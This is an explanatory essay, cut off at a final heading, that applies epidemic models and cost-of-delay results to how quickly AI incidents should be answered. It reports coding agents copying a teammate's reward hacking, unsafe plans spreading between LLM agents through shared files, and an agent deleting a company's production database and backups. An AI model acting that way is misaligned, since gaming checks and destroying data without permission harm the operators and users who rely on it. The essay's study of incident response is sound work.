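# The cost of delay in responding to AI incidents: what epidemic control shows

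## AI incidents, growing harm and the delay before a response

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Some incidents are over in seconds, but in others the harm keeps growing until somebody intervenes, so the timing of the response matters as well as its strength. Responders then need to know how much sooner to act when harm grows quickly. Epidemiologists face the same question with infectious disease and have mathematical tools for answering it. In *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic and found that even short delays can raise total cost substantially if the disease is severe.

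### What counts as an AI incident

Institutions disagree about whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the harms that count as harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harms. This broader definition suits the study of response delays, because the best time to respond may be before any harm has occurred.

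The US standards agency NIST draws its line elsewhere. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separate attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. That helps in deciding whom to call, but it says little about how fast things will get worse. For timing it is more useful to sort incidents by the way their harm builds up:

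- Misbehaviour can spread between AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied coding agents that could see and copy a teammate's cheating.
- A faulty model or feature can reach many users at once. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, describes AI features that companies withdrew within days.
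- A theft or deletion can happen once and be over. A coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The effect of delay depends on the kind of incident. When misbehaviour spreads between agents, each new case can cause more cases, so the harm can accelerate. A faulty release does harm through use, so the total grows at a steady rate unless the number of users is also growing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour produced by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at the peak of one incident. At that rate, each extra day of delay adds about 160,000 images, whether it is the first day or the fifth.

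Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to PocketOS's founder, the agent deleted the company's database with a single command to its cloud provider. The provider's system let the same command wipe the backups. No one could have stepped in, and people could only deal with the aftermath, which included a 30-hour outage. At the other extreme, a developer can act before any user is exposed. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

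### The parts of the delay

Response delay is the time from the start of an incident until a response takes effect. It consists of the time spent on detection, decision and execution.

The detection stage lasts until someone who could act knows that something is wrong. Public records give a rough idea of how long this takes for outsiders. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that reports can come days to months after the event, and they give a mean lag of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. A company whose car has crashed presumably knows far sooner, so the figure is a much better guide to the delay for regulators and researchers who depend on published accounts than to the delay for operators.

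The decision stage runs from learning of an incident to ordering a measure. Its length depends heavily on the trigger, the observed level of harm or the warning sign at which a response starts. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of escalation criteria to ten documented incidents and compared the criteria with existing law. They point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, mostly require reporting only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a critical safety incident only after death, bodily injury or property damage. For a few diseases, including smallpox, the World Health Organization's rules instead require states to report regardless of the number of cases. A trigger that requires harm delays detection by the authorities and decisions by everyone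 who waits on them.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that even a robust estimate of risk cannot produce action where no institution exists to respond. In data on deepfakes, meaning fake images, audio or video of real people, they found that risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and did not return to its earlier level in the following 43 months.

Execution covers carrying out the measure and waiting for it to work. A company that withdraws a feature has to ship the change, and the change has to reach people's devices. Execution is harder with misbehaving agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists messages, shared files, tool outputs and writable services as ways an unsafe plan can pass from one agent to another. If an operator shuts down the first agent but leaves its notes in a shared folder, the incident isn't over, because other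 agents can still pick up the plan from those notes.

### Doubling, reproduction and saturation

Growth is exponential when the number of new cases is proportional to the number of existing ones. The usual way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time in which a growing harm becomes twice as large. With *N*₀ cases at the start and a doubling time *T*, the number after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

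Ten cases that double daily become 80 after three days and 1,280 after seven. Suppose the response delay is seven days, with four for detection, two for decision and one for execution. Cutting a day from any of these stages leaves 640 cases instead of 1,280. If the whole response had taken three days, cutting one would have prevented only 40 cases. Each doubling adds as many cases as had built up before it, so the last day of a long delay adds far more cases than the last day of a short one. For the same reason, the response window, the longest delay that keeps harm below a chosen limit, shrinks as the doubling time gets shorter.

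Doubling time describes how fast cases grow, and epidemiologists use two other quantities to explain that growth. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The generation interval is the time between one case arising and the cases it causes. If *R* is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and so on. According to Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, waiting *k* generations before acting makes the outbreak roughly *R*^*k* times as large. At *R* = 2, waiting ten generations gives a factor of 1,024.

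How long ten generations last is a separate matter. If each takes five days, the thousandfold increase takes fifty days. If agents reread a shared file every hour and pick up a bad habit from it each time, the same increase takes ten hours, with exactly the same *R*. When every generation interval has the same length (a simplification, since real ones vary), the link is

doubling time = generation interval × ln 2 / ln *R*.

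The doubling time equals the generation interval at *R* = 2, is half that interval at *R* = 4, and is nearly four times that interval at *R* = 1.2. An incident can therefore grow quickly either because each case causes many others or because each case causes them soon, so estimating how much time is left requires both numbers.

An outbreak shrinks only when *R* is below 1, because each generation of cases is then smaller than the one before. A measure that cuts *R* from 3 to 1.5 therefore slows the growth without stopping it, and Contreras and colleagues warn that this mostly delays the wave.

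An outbreak's growth slows as fewer unaffected people or systems remain to be reached. This slowing is called saturation. In a company that runs 2,000 agents, the 1,280 cases on day seven cannot become 2,560 on day eight, and growth would have slowed well before then because more contacts would be with agents already affected. Small, closed groups saturate early. Contreras and colleagues give the example of a household in which the first patient infects everybody else, leaving nobody for the second generation to infect.

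### How a compartment model works

A compartment model combines these quantities by dividing a population into groups and moving people between them at set rates. Müller and colleagues use three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infectious people, who have it and pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune for a while. Susceptible people become infectious by meeting infectious people, so the number of new infections depends on the size of both groups. Infectious people recover at a steady rate, and recovered people slowly lose their immunity and become susceptible again.

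An epidemic model needs no separate rule for saturation, because growth slows as the susceptible group shrinks. For example, in a population of 1,000, 10 people might be infectious and the rest susceptible, with an illness that lasts five days on average and a reproduction number of 2 in a fully susceptible population. Each infectious person would cause two cases in five days, or 0.4 a day. On the first day, the 10 cause about four new cases while about two people recover, so the infectious group grows from 10 to about 12. Later there might be 100 infectious people and only 500 susceptible ones. Half of all contacts are then with people who are no longer susceptible, so the 100 cause 20 new cases a day while 20 people recover, and the infectious group stops growing.

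Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent have adapted this scheme to AI agents, with each working session of an agent as the unit. A session is susceptible while its context is clean, exposed once it has received a piece of another agent's unsafe work, and infected when it carries the unsafe plan further. It counts as recovered when it corrects itself or someone isolates or resets it, but recovery gives no lasting immunity.

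Unlike most diseases, which spread through exposure, a failure can arise in a session without any exposure. The paper calls this accidental mutation. Even if the chance is one in 100,000 per decision, a fleet that makes 100,000 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one such failure. Making failures rarer helps, but a large enough fleet will still need a way to respond to them.

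In the simplest case Wu and colleagues consider, the reproduction number is *R* = *d* × *q*, where *d* is the number of other sessions to which a misbehaving session hands its work before it recovers or is stopped, and *q* is the probability that a recipient takes up the unsafe plan. If there are five handoffs and one recipient in four takes up the plan, *R* is 1.25 and the behaviour can spread. If operators isolate such sessions sooner, after three handoffs on average, *R* falls to 0.75, and one initial misbehaving session leads to an expected total of four affected sessions, including itself. In this model, a faster response can prevent growth altogether as well as shorten it. These numbers are illustrative, because Wu and colleagues did not measure handoff or recovery rates in a running system. They also state that their work does not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

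### Why anyone compares AI incidents with epidemics

The first reason is that some AI incidents spread from case to case, which the Tencent model represents explicitly. Epidemic terms such as "reproduction number" and "generation interval" apply to these incidents with little adjustment. They fit a faulty release badly and a one-time deletion not at all, because one case does not cause the next in either kind of incident.

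The second reason, which applies more widely, is that people in both fields have to choose before the facts are clear. Abraham and colleagues explain that a rising count of AI incidents is hard to interpret because systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have started to pay attention. Health agencies had similar trouble with COVID-19 case counts. They coped by declaring phases, such as emergence, acceleration and decline, and tying measures to each phase. Abraham and colleagues want experts to do the same for AI incidents, arguing that decisions about them "cannot wait for perfect data".

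A government that acts early also risks looking as if it has overreacted. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made this point in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), written during the first wave of COVID-19. Many people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March of that year, so a government that wanted to respond in time had to act before there was agreement. Krakovna was writing about advanced AI arriving over years, and an incident that unfolds over hours leaves even less time for agreement to form.

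Müller and colleagues do not discuss AI incidents. Applying their result to them is an inference, which requires at least that harm spreads from case to case and that countermeasures have downsides of their own. In their model, the delay is a single number, not divided into detection, decision and execution. It runs from a day when one person in 10,000 is already infectious, about 8,000 people in Germany. The response delay of an AI incident runs from the first case, so it includes the early, unnoticed spread that happens before the delay in their model begins.

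## The epidemic model that measures the cost of delay

Müller and colleagues simulated an epidemic and put a price on the damage to society from both infections and countermeasures such as masks and lockdowns. They had a computer search for the response with the lowest total cost, then repeated the search with the response delayed by a number of days. They call the resulting rise in total cost the "cost of waiting".

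### The equations of spread

Let *S* be the susceptible share of the population and *I* the infectious share, which epidemiologists call the prevalence. The recovered group makes up the rest, 1 − *S* − *I*. Two equations describe how the shares change:

d*S*/d*t* = −*R*₀(1 − *M*) γ *I* *S* + ν(1 − *S* − *I*)

d*I*/d*t* = *R*₀(1 − *M*) γ *I* *S* − γ *I*

*R*₀ is the basic reproduction number, the value of *R* when nobody is immune and there are no measures in place. *M* is the strength of mitigation, where 0 means no measures and 1 would mean no transmission. Infectious people recover at rate γ, and recovered people lose their immunity at rate ν. The term containing both *I* and *S* counts new infections, so it is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. Epidemiologists call this an SIRS model, after the order in which people pass through the groups.

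In a December 2025 preprint, Müller and colleagues use default values of 2 for *R*₀, 0.1 per day for the recovery rate γ and 0.01 per day for ν, the rate at which immunity is lost, so an illness lasts ten days on average and immunity lasts 100. They say they assumed these values because they weren't simulating a particular disease, though they kept the recovery rate close to that of COVID-19. If 8,000 people in Germany are infectious on day zero, the equations give about 1,600 new infections and 800 recoveries on the first day, so the number of infectious people grows by about 10% a day.

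### Two costs and a severity weight

Mitigation that cuts transmission by a fraction *M* costs *M*/(1 − *M*) per day. Halving transmission costs 1 unit, cutting it by two thirds costs 2, and cutting it by 90% costs 9. Müller and colleagues justify the steep rise by arguing that any sensible government starts with low-cost measures such as hygiene advice and turns to lockdowns only when it needs more. The cost grows without limit as *M* approaches 1, because some contacts, such as those between nurses and patients, can't stop.

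The daily cost of infections depends on prevalence:

*C*_I = *I*/*v* + *v*(*I* − 0.001) × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(1000(*I* − 0.001)))] + *w*,

with *v* = 4.7913 and *w* = 0.0012885. It looks worse than it is. The square bracket is a smooth switch that turns on around a prevalence of 0.1%, which stands for the point where hospitals are full. Below that point each additional patient costs more than the last, because care gets worse as staff run short. Above it the cost is close to a straight line with a slope of 5, since every further patient gets the same poor care. The constant *w* makes the cost zero when nobody is infectious.

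The total cost adds the two over the length *T* of the simulation:

*C*_tot = ∫₀ᵀ (*a* *C*_I + *C*_M) d*t*.

Here *C*_M is the mitigation cost and *a* is the severity, the weight given to infections relative to mitigation. With *a* = 10, a day on which about 2% of the population is infectious costs as much as a day of measures that halve transmission. With *a* = 1, the same day of infections costs a tenth as much.

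Severity combines the risk of hospital treatment or death with a value judgement about how much freedom or income a population is willing to give up to avoid that risk. Two countries facing the same virus could therefore use different values of *a* without either making a scientific mistake. The paper uses a default of 10 to represent a disease like COVID-19 before people had immunity.

### How the optimiser works

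*M* can take a different value each day, so a simulation of 455 days has 455 settings to tune. The program starts with a schedule of measures, simulates the epidemic and adds up the cost. It then calculates how much a slight change in each day's setting would change the total. Testing the days one at a time would take hundreds of simulations per round, so the program uses automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through a single run to find the effect of every setting at once. A standard algorithm called L-BFGS then adjusts the whole schedule, and the cycle repeats until the cost stops falling.

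This procedure finds a local minimum, meaning a schedule that no small change improves, so a completely different schedule might still be better. For an epidemic with constant *R*₀, though, the long-run problem can also be solved with algebra, and the solution shows the same pattern as the simulations.

### Why the best response is all or nothing

With a constant *R*₀, the best response to a mild disease is to do nothing, and the best response to a severe one is to hold mitigation at *M* = 1 − 1/*R*₀, the level at which each case causes just one more. This level is much less strict than the strictest possible lockdown. At *R*₀ = 2, it means halving transmission. As severity rises, the optimum jumps from doing nothing to this level.

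A jump is surprising, since both costs change smoothly with *M*. The explanation is easiest to see with an infection cost that is a straight line. Write *x* for 1/(1 − *M*). Mitigation then costs *x* − 1. If the measures stay in place for a long time, prevalence settles at

*I* = ν/(γ + ν) × (1 − *x*/*R*₀).

Both expressions are straight lines in *x*, so the total cost is too, and it is lowest at one end of the range. That is either *x* = 1, which means no mitigation, or *x* = *R*₀, where infections disappear in the long run and stricter measures would be wasted. Each further infection avoided costs the same as the one before, so if avoiding the first is worthwhile, avoiding the rest is too.

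With the default parameters and a slope of 5, the long-run daily costs are:

| Mitigation *M* | Prevalence | Mitigation cost | Total at *a* = 1 | Total at *a* = 4.4 | Total at *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| 1/3 | 2.3% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a severity of 10, the half-measure in the middle row is worse than full mitigation but much better than no mitigation. "All or nothing" describes the best choice and doesn't mean that a government unable to do everything should do nothing.

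The switch comes at a severity of 4.4. Müller and colleagues report this value for the threshold (γ + ν)*R*₀/ν, but the formula gives 22 with the preprint's parameters. The formula is for an infection cost with a slope of 1, whereas the cost used in the simulations has a slope of 5 above the hospital threshold, and 22 divided by 5 is 4.4.

The threshold also depends heavily on immunity. If people lost immunity immediately after recovery, ν would be very large and the threshold would fall from 4.4 to 0.4, because half the population would be ill at any time if the disease were left alone. In the Tencent model of AI agents, recovered sessions gain no lasting protection. If the rest of the comparison held, mitigation would be justified for much milder harms than in the epidemic.

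According to the preprint, an intermediate level of mitigation is never optimal. The proof in the published version covers only infection costs that grow no faster than prevalence, combined with mitigation costs for which *C*_M′(*M*)(1 − *M*)² doesn't increase between no mitigation and full suppression. In a case that breaks both conditions, with an infection cost that grows with the square of prevalence, the best *M* rose smoothly with severity instead of jumping.

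The proof also doesn't cover the paper's own infection cost, because that cost curve bends at the hospital threshold. A simplified version, with a slope of 1 below the threshold and 5 above it, produces a third regime in which, at intermediate severities, it is best to let the disease circulate at exactly the prevalence that fills the hospitals. Only a trace of this regime remains with the smooth curve used in the main simulations, where long-run prevalence falls gradually from about 0.3% to zero beyond the critical severity. A harm that becomes much worse past some capacity limit may therefore call for an intermediate response that keeps it just under the limit.

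### What a delay costs

The delay experiment starts with 0.01% of the population infectious. *M* stays at zero until day δ, after which the optimiser can choose any schedule. Each run lasts 455 days. According to the preprint, simulations end with a 90-day wind-down in which *R*₀ falls towards zero, which would leave a year of ordinary spread.

At a severity of 10, the best immediate response results in 5.16% of the population catching the disease over the whole run. If the response starts seven days late, the share rises to 5.55%. That is 7.56% more infections, or roughly 300,000 more people in a country the size of Germany, while the total cost rises by only 1.18%.

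The two percentages differ because mitigation costs so much. If 5.16% of people are ill for ten days each, their infections cost at most 26 units over the run, with the slope at its full value of 5. A year of measures that halve transmission costs about 365. Most of that cost remains whether the response begins on day zero or day seven. On these rough figures, a 1.18% rise equals the cost of about four extra days of measures.

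Almost all of the additional infections happen after the response has begun. By the model's equations, about 0.02% of the population is newly infected during the week of waiting, while the final difference is 0.39 percentage points. This is probably because the optimal response starts with strict measures and then relaxes to a level that holds cases roughly steady, so an outbreak that was twice as large at the start can go on producing extra cases for months. A response that wiped out the disease quickly would give a different result.

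Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that "even short delays can substantially increase total costs" if the disease is severe. At their default severity, a one-week delay adds 1.18%, which is hard to call substantial. The claim has more support at higher severities and longer delays. They plot the total cost for severities of 1, 10, 20 and 50 with delays of up to 200 days, and the penalty grows with severity because *a* multiplies the cost of infections but not the cost of mitigation. An uncontrolled first wave at *R*₀ = 2 infects about 80% of the population. Such a wave costs around 400 units at a severity of 10, comparable to a year of suppression, and around 2,000 at a severity of 50.

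For a mild disease the penalty vanishes. At a severity of 1 the optimiser never uses mitigation, so postponing it changes nothing.

Each further day of delay also adds less to the penalty once the response starts after the uncontrolled first wave would have peaked, at about day 90 with the default parameters. By then, saturation has slowed the spread, and many of the infections that an early response would have prevented have already happened. A late response is still better than none, in part because immunity fades, leaving later infections to prevent.

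Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. An optimiser that is free to act from day zero can always choose to do nothing for the first week, so forcing it to wait can never lower the total cost. A late response can also never have a higher total cost than no response, because doing nothing is among its options. The experiment can therefore measure the size of the penalty for delay, but it could not have shown that waiting helps. In some epidemic models, waiting is the better choice, usually because the responders have less freedom.

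### One week is one doubling

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so cases grow at the rate (*R*₀ − 1)γ. With the default values this is 0.1 per day, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.1, or about seven days. The rule for equal generation intervals would give ten days. Growth is faster in this model because some people infect others soon after falling ill, and the people they infect can then start infecting others earlier.

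So the seven-day delay allows one doubling, from 0.01% of the population to 0.02%. A faster disease would grow more in that time. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* estimates that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days when nothing slowed the spread, which multiplies cases by five in a week. The severity of 10 may suit COVID-19 before people had immunity, but the default speed of spread is less than half of Europe's in early 2020, so the figure of 1.18% shouldn't be read as the effect of a week's delay in that pandemic.

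Müller and colleagues didn't test how the penalty for delay changes as spread gets faster, which would be useful to know. Their additional delay runs all use the same speed of spread, and they change the reproduction number only in their simulations of seasonal disease. The preprint's supplement shows delay runs with severities of 1 and 50 and with two other mitigation cost functions, and the published paper describes the same two kinds of variation. With the other cost functions, total cost still rises as the delay gets longer.

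The missing result isn't obvious from the equations either. Raising *R*₀ makes an outbreak grow faster, but it also makes suppression more expensive. At *R*₀ = 3, holding cases steady costs 2 units a day instead of 1. The critical severity also rises. In the straight-line version it equals 2.2 × *R*₀, which passes 10 when *R*₀ is about 4.5. Beyond that point, the lowest-cost long-run response to a disease of severity 10 is no mitigation. This long-run comparison ignores the first wave, so it doesn't settle what would happen in a 455-day run. But it does show that faster spread doesn't necessarily raise the cost of delay, at least when it comes from a higher *R*₀ that also makes suppression more expensive. AI incidents may spread orders of magnitude faster or slower than a disease, and the study alone gives no rule for adjusting the response time.

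### Timing by transmission instead of case numbers

The seasonal simulations include no delay, but they bear on the choice of a trigger. *R*₀ varies between 1 in summer and 3 in winter, and the best mitigation rises and falls with it, so it is strictest in midwinter. Prevalence peaks three months later, in spring, because cases keep accumulating as long as each one causes more than one other. A government that set its measures by the number of people currently ill would therefore be strictest three months too late.

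Müller and colleagues compared the optimal schedule with constant measures of the same average strength. The two cost nearly the same to carry out, but the optimal schedule lowered the total cost by 24% and the peak of infections by 97%. That 24% is far larger than the 1.18% for a week's delay, although the optimiser was given the exact timing of winter. Müller and colleagues conclude that measures should counteract the conditions for spread before prevalence rises. An operator of AI agents could likewise tighten controls when agents gain a new shared channel, before any misbehaviour has passed through it.

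### What the model leaves out

Müller and colleagues assume perfect knowledge. Their optimiser has the exact value of *R*₀, the whole future course of the epidemic, and immediate data on the effect of every measure. Real responders get their data late. According to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, the effect of physical distancing typically didn't show until at least nine days after it began, and confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time. Assuming perfect knowledge also removes the best argument for waiting, which is that another week of data could improve the decision.

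The model also leaves out chance. This matters little with 8,000 people already infectious, because chance effects average out, but it matters a great deal when an outbreak begins with one case. At *R*₀ = 2, and with recovery as these equations assume it, an outbreak that starts from a single person has a 50% chance of dying out without any response. A model that begins at 8,000 cases therefore omits early alarms about outbreaks that would have died out on their own. Prevalence in the equations can also become tiny but never reach zero, so no response in the model ends the outbreak for good.

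In the model, mitigation costs the same however many people are ill. The paper calls this a limitation, because health workers can trace and isolate contacts cheaply while cases are few. This probably makes early action look less valuable than it is. The model also leaves out lasting economic damage, such as workers leaving the labour force for good. Including it could favour short, strict measures over long, moderate ones. The model also gives everybody the same risk and the same number of contacts. Differences between groups could make the jump between doing nothing and full mitigation more gradual, or limit it to part of the population.

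The model's costs are in arbitrary units. Only the ratio between infection cost and mitigation cost affects the result, so nobody can convert the 1.18% into euros or deaths without deciding what a day of restrictions is worth. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, by contrast, estimated how many deaths a week's delay caused. *Taking appropriate protective measures during pandemics* (2026), a statement from the research group's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, says that the aim is to find general principles and that such a simple model can't be applied directly to individual diseases.

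## Epidemic models in which a later response is better

In Müller and colleagues' simulations, waiting could never lower the total cost, partly because the optimiser could keep measures in place for the whole run. Governments often can't do that, so some epidemic models limit how long measures can last. In several of these models, the best response starts weeks after the outbreak does. Waiting can also look better under a different aim, such as ending the outbreak soon. These reasons for waiting rarely apply to AI incidents.

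### Why delay usually raises the cost

Hondou (2021), in *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes*, proved a general result against delay. Suppose two countries begin with the same number of cases and must end with that number. One holds cases level by keeping the reproduction number at 1. The other lets cases grow, then takes measures strict enough to bring them back down. The country that waits has more infections, and Hondou showed that it also pays more for its measures.

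The proof assumes that each further cut in *R* costs more than the last, as in the model of Müller and colleagues. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow or shrink at a rate proportional to *R* − 1. A country that lets *R* rise above 1 must later spend time below 1 to bring cases back down, so its *R* averages 1, the same as if it had held *R* at 1 throughout. Because each further cut costs more, letting *R* rise above 1 saves less than pushing it below 1 costs.

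For example, suppose *R* is 2 without measures. The mitigation cost from the previous section is then 2/*R* − 1 per day. Holding *R* at 1 for 30 days costs 30 units. Doing nothing for 10 days and then holding *R* at 0.5 for 20 days brings cases back to the same level but costs 60 units.

*Timely pandemic countermeasures reduce both health damage and economic loss* (Hondou, 2022) extended the proof to outbreaks that end with more or fewer cases than they began with. Steady growth never costs more than fast growth followed by slow growth to the same final number. Strict measures that loosen later cost more than steady growth but also prevent more infections, so the proof can't rank the two, and the choice between them depends on severity.

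The cost assumption can fail in an AI incident. An operator whose only option is to switch off a whole service has no less disruptive way to hold *R* at 1. Even then, by the same arithmetic, undoing a given amount of growth takes the same number of days offline whether they come early or late, so delay saves nothing and allows more harm in the meantime.

### Measures that follow case numbers

Governments often tighten measures when cases rise and relax them when cases fall, so cases swing up and down. Hondou gives a formula for the average number of cases over regular swings. If cases swing between a tenth of the starting level and ten times that level, the average is more than twice what it would be if cases stayed at the starting level.

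Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics*, looked for the best policy in models where infections happen by chance and measures can respond to prevalence in any way. When the cost of measures grew with the number of infected people, as it does for isolation and treatment, a constant level of control did best until the outbreak neared herd immunity, when enough people are immune for cases to fall without measures. This makes sense because if ten times as many cases make control ten times as expensive and ten times as useful, the best level of control stays the same. A policy of doing nothing below a threshold and applying the strictest measures above it could cost several times as much, although it came close to the best policy when the threshold was very low.

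The result changes when measures burden the whole population, as business closures do. Closing every business to stop a handful of infections may not be worth the disruption, and it can be better to tighten measures as prevalence rises. Similarly, isolating a misbehaving AI agent causes about the same disruption per agent however many there are, so it makes sense to do it from the first case. Halting the entire fleet is as disruptive for one misbehaving agent as for a hundred, so operators may be justified in waiting until more agents misbehave.

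### A lockdown on a fixed budget

Hondou's proofs cover only the phase in which cases grow exponentially, so they leave out saturation. Britton and Leskelä (2022), in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, included saturation and gave the government a limited budget, which it uses up in proportion to the strictness and length of its measures. A budget of 15, for instance, allows 15 days of complete lockdown or 20 days of measures that cut transmission by 75%. In their model, recovered people are permanently immune.

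In one epidemic model, total infections are provably lowest when the whole budget is spent on a single lockdown, as strict as possible, started at the best time. The simulations start with 1,000 infectious people in a population of 10 million, a reproduction number of 3 and an illness that lasts five days on average. If a complete lockdown is possible, it should start after 24.94 days, exactly when the uncontrolled epidemic reaches herd immunity.

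By that day, two thirds of the population have caught the disease and cases are at their peak. Each case now causes fewer than one other, but there are so many that, without intervention, the outbreak would bring the total infected to 94% of people. Epidemiologists call the infections beyond the herd immunity threshold the overshoot. In this model, no temporary measure can keep total infections below about two thirds, because cases would start to rise again once it ended. A temporary lockdown can therefore prevent only the overshoot, and stopping transmission at the peak prevents most of it.

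With measures that cut transmission by at most 75% and a budget of 15, the results are:

| Response | Start | Length | Total infected | Peak prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Fewest total infections | Day 23.6 | 20 days | 75.8% | 28.9% |
| Lowest peak | Day 17.0 | 36.6 days | 84.3% | 7.5% |

The lockdown that minimises total infections hardly lowers the peak. A country with too few hospital beds would be far better off with the earlier response, even though more people would catch the disease in the end.

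More restrictions can even make things worse. In Britton and Leskelä's model, starting the 20-day lockdown a week earlier and keeping the same end date raised total infections from 75.8% to 90.7% of the population. The longer lockdown prevented infections while cases were still fairly low, so more people were susceptible when it ended, and a second wave followed. A 27-day lockdown that began on day 23.4 lowered the total to 72.3%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. In this model, adding days at the end of a lockdown never does harm.

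The advice to wait applies only to strict measures. Mild ones should start immediately, because they take a long time to use up the budget. Britton and Leskelä also warn that the best response could be quite different if a vaccine were coming, or if a disease were severe enough for a society to keep restrictions indefinitely. Their equations, like those of Müller and colleagues, can't represent a country that eliminates the disease early.

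### Rebound and the choice of goal

*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) explains why acting early can achieve little. An outbreak needs both infectious and susceptible people. A short, strict measure reduces the number of infectious people but leaves the number of susceptible people almost unchanged. If the measure ends early in the outbreak, cases rise again and the same wave arrives later.

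During the 2009 influenza pandemic, many schools outside Mexico closed after the first observed infection. When they reopened, nearly as many pupils were susceptible as before, so a new introduction could cause an outbreak almost as large as the one the closure had delayed. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* describes a similar case. In early 1919 the authorities closed schools and theatres and required masks in public. Cases stayed low, so the authorities lifted most measures on 1 March. Cases then rose exponentially, and the measures were back before the end of the month.

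Records from US cities in 1918 fit the same explanation. According to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, cities with a smaller first wave tended to have a larger second one, partly because more of their residents were still susceptible. The cities also differed in other ways, so the records are weaker evidence that waiting helps than that epidemics can rebound.

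The best time to start a measure depends on its goal. Di Lauro and colleagues modelled a measure that blocks four in five transmissions of a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5. They found that total infections were lowest if the measure began when about 60% of people had caught the disease, close to the peak. Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, also found that the best time for a single quarantine is close to herd immunity, including in populations where some people have far more contacts than others. To lower the peak, a measure must start earlier, so that the wave before it and the rebound after it are equally high. To postpone infections until better treatments arrive, it should start immediately.

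Starting earlier than the optimal time may only slightly increase total infections. In *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026) simulated a measure that cut transmission by 30% for four times the average length of the illness, with a reproduction number of 1.8. Starting when 30% of people had caught the disease gave the fewest infections, 63% of the population. Starting at 12% raised total infections to 66% but nearly halved the peak.

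All of these calculations assume that the government knows exactly how the outbreak will develop. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when it gets the timing wrong. They used a reproduction number of 3 and measures that could last 28 days. With perfect timing, the best measures cut the peak share of the population infected at one time from about 30% to under 15%. The same measures barely lowered the peak if they began a week late. Starting a week early was also less effective than perfect timing, but the large wave then came after the measures instead of before them, when the government would know more and might be able to act again. Morris and colleagues therefore advise acting early, although the optimum in their model involves waiting.

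Britton and Leskelä found no such advantage when the aim was to limit total infections. Starting too early was about as bad as starting too late. However, their fixed budget doesn't allow a second lockdown, and a government that could fund another would risk less by starting early.

### When delay shortens an outbreak

Farmers may be unable to move or export animals until an outbreak of livestock disease is over, so the outbreak's length matters as well as its size. In *Time-optimal control strategies in SIR epidemic models*, Bolzoni, Bonacini and colleagues (2017) looked for the quickest way to end an outbreak, with no limit on how long measures could last and no penalty for using them. The best policy was either full control from the start or a period of no control followed by full control until the end. In some cases, the best policy began control only after the outbreak had peaked.

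The explanation is again that the disease uses up susceptible animals. Weak control slows this without stopping the spread, so the outbreak lasts longer. In some simulations, isolating animals or reducing transmission from the first day made the outbreak last two to five times as long as it did with no control. Delaying control could end the outbreak soonest even when immediate control would have made cases fall at once.

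A later response can make an outbreak shorter but larger. Bolzoni and colleagues cite four models of foot-and-mouth disease on UK farms that were run with vaccination starting on day 7 and on day 14. In two of the models, the later start reduced the median length of the outbreak, the 95th percentile of its length, or both. In all four, it increased the number of infected farms.

Delay doesn't always shorten an outbreak. *Evaluating the Impact of Epidemic Control via State-Dependent Markovian Switching Modeling* (2026) compares early and late strict measures in a model that includes chance. Early measures reduced the average number of infected people from 33.5 to 21.8 and the average length from 14.4 weeks to 13.0. Waiting probably had no advantage because an outbreak this small can die out long before it runs short of susceptible people. Many AI incidents also start small, and operators can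 sometimes stop them before they grow.

### When an AI incident would reward waiting

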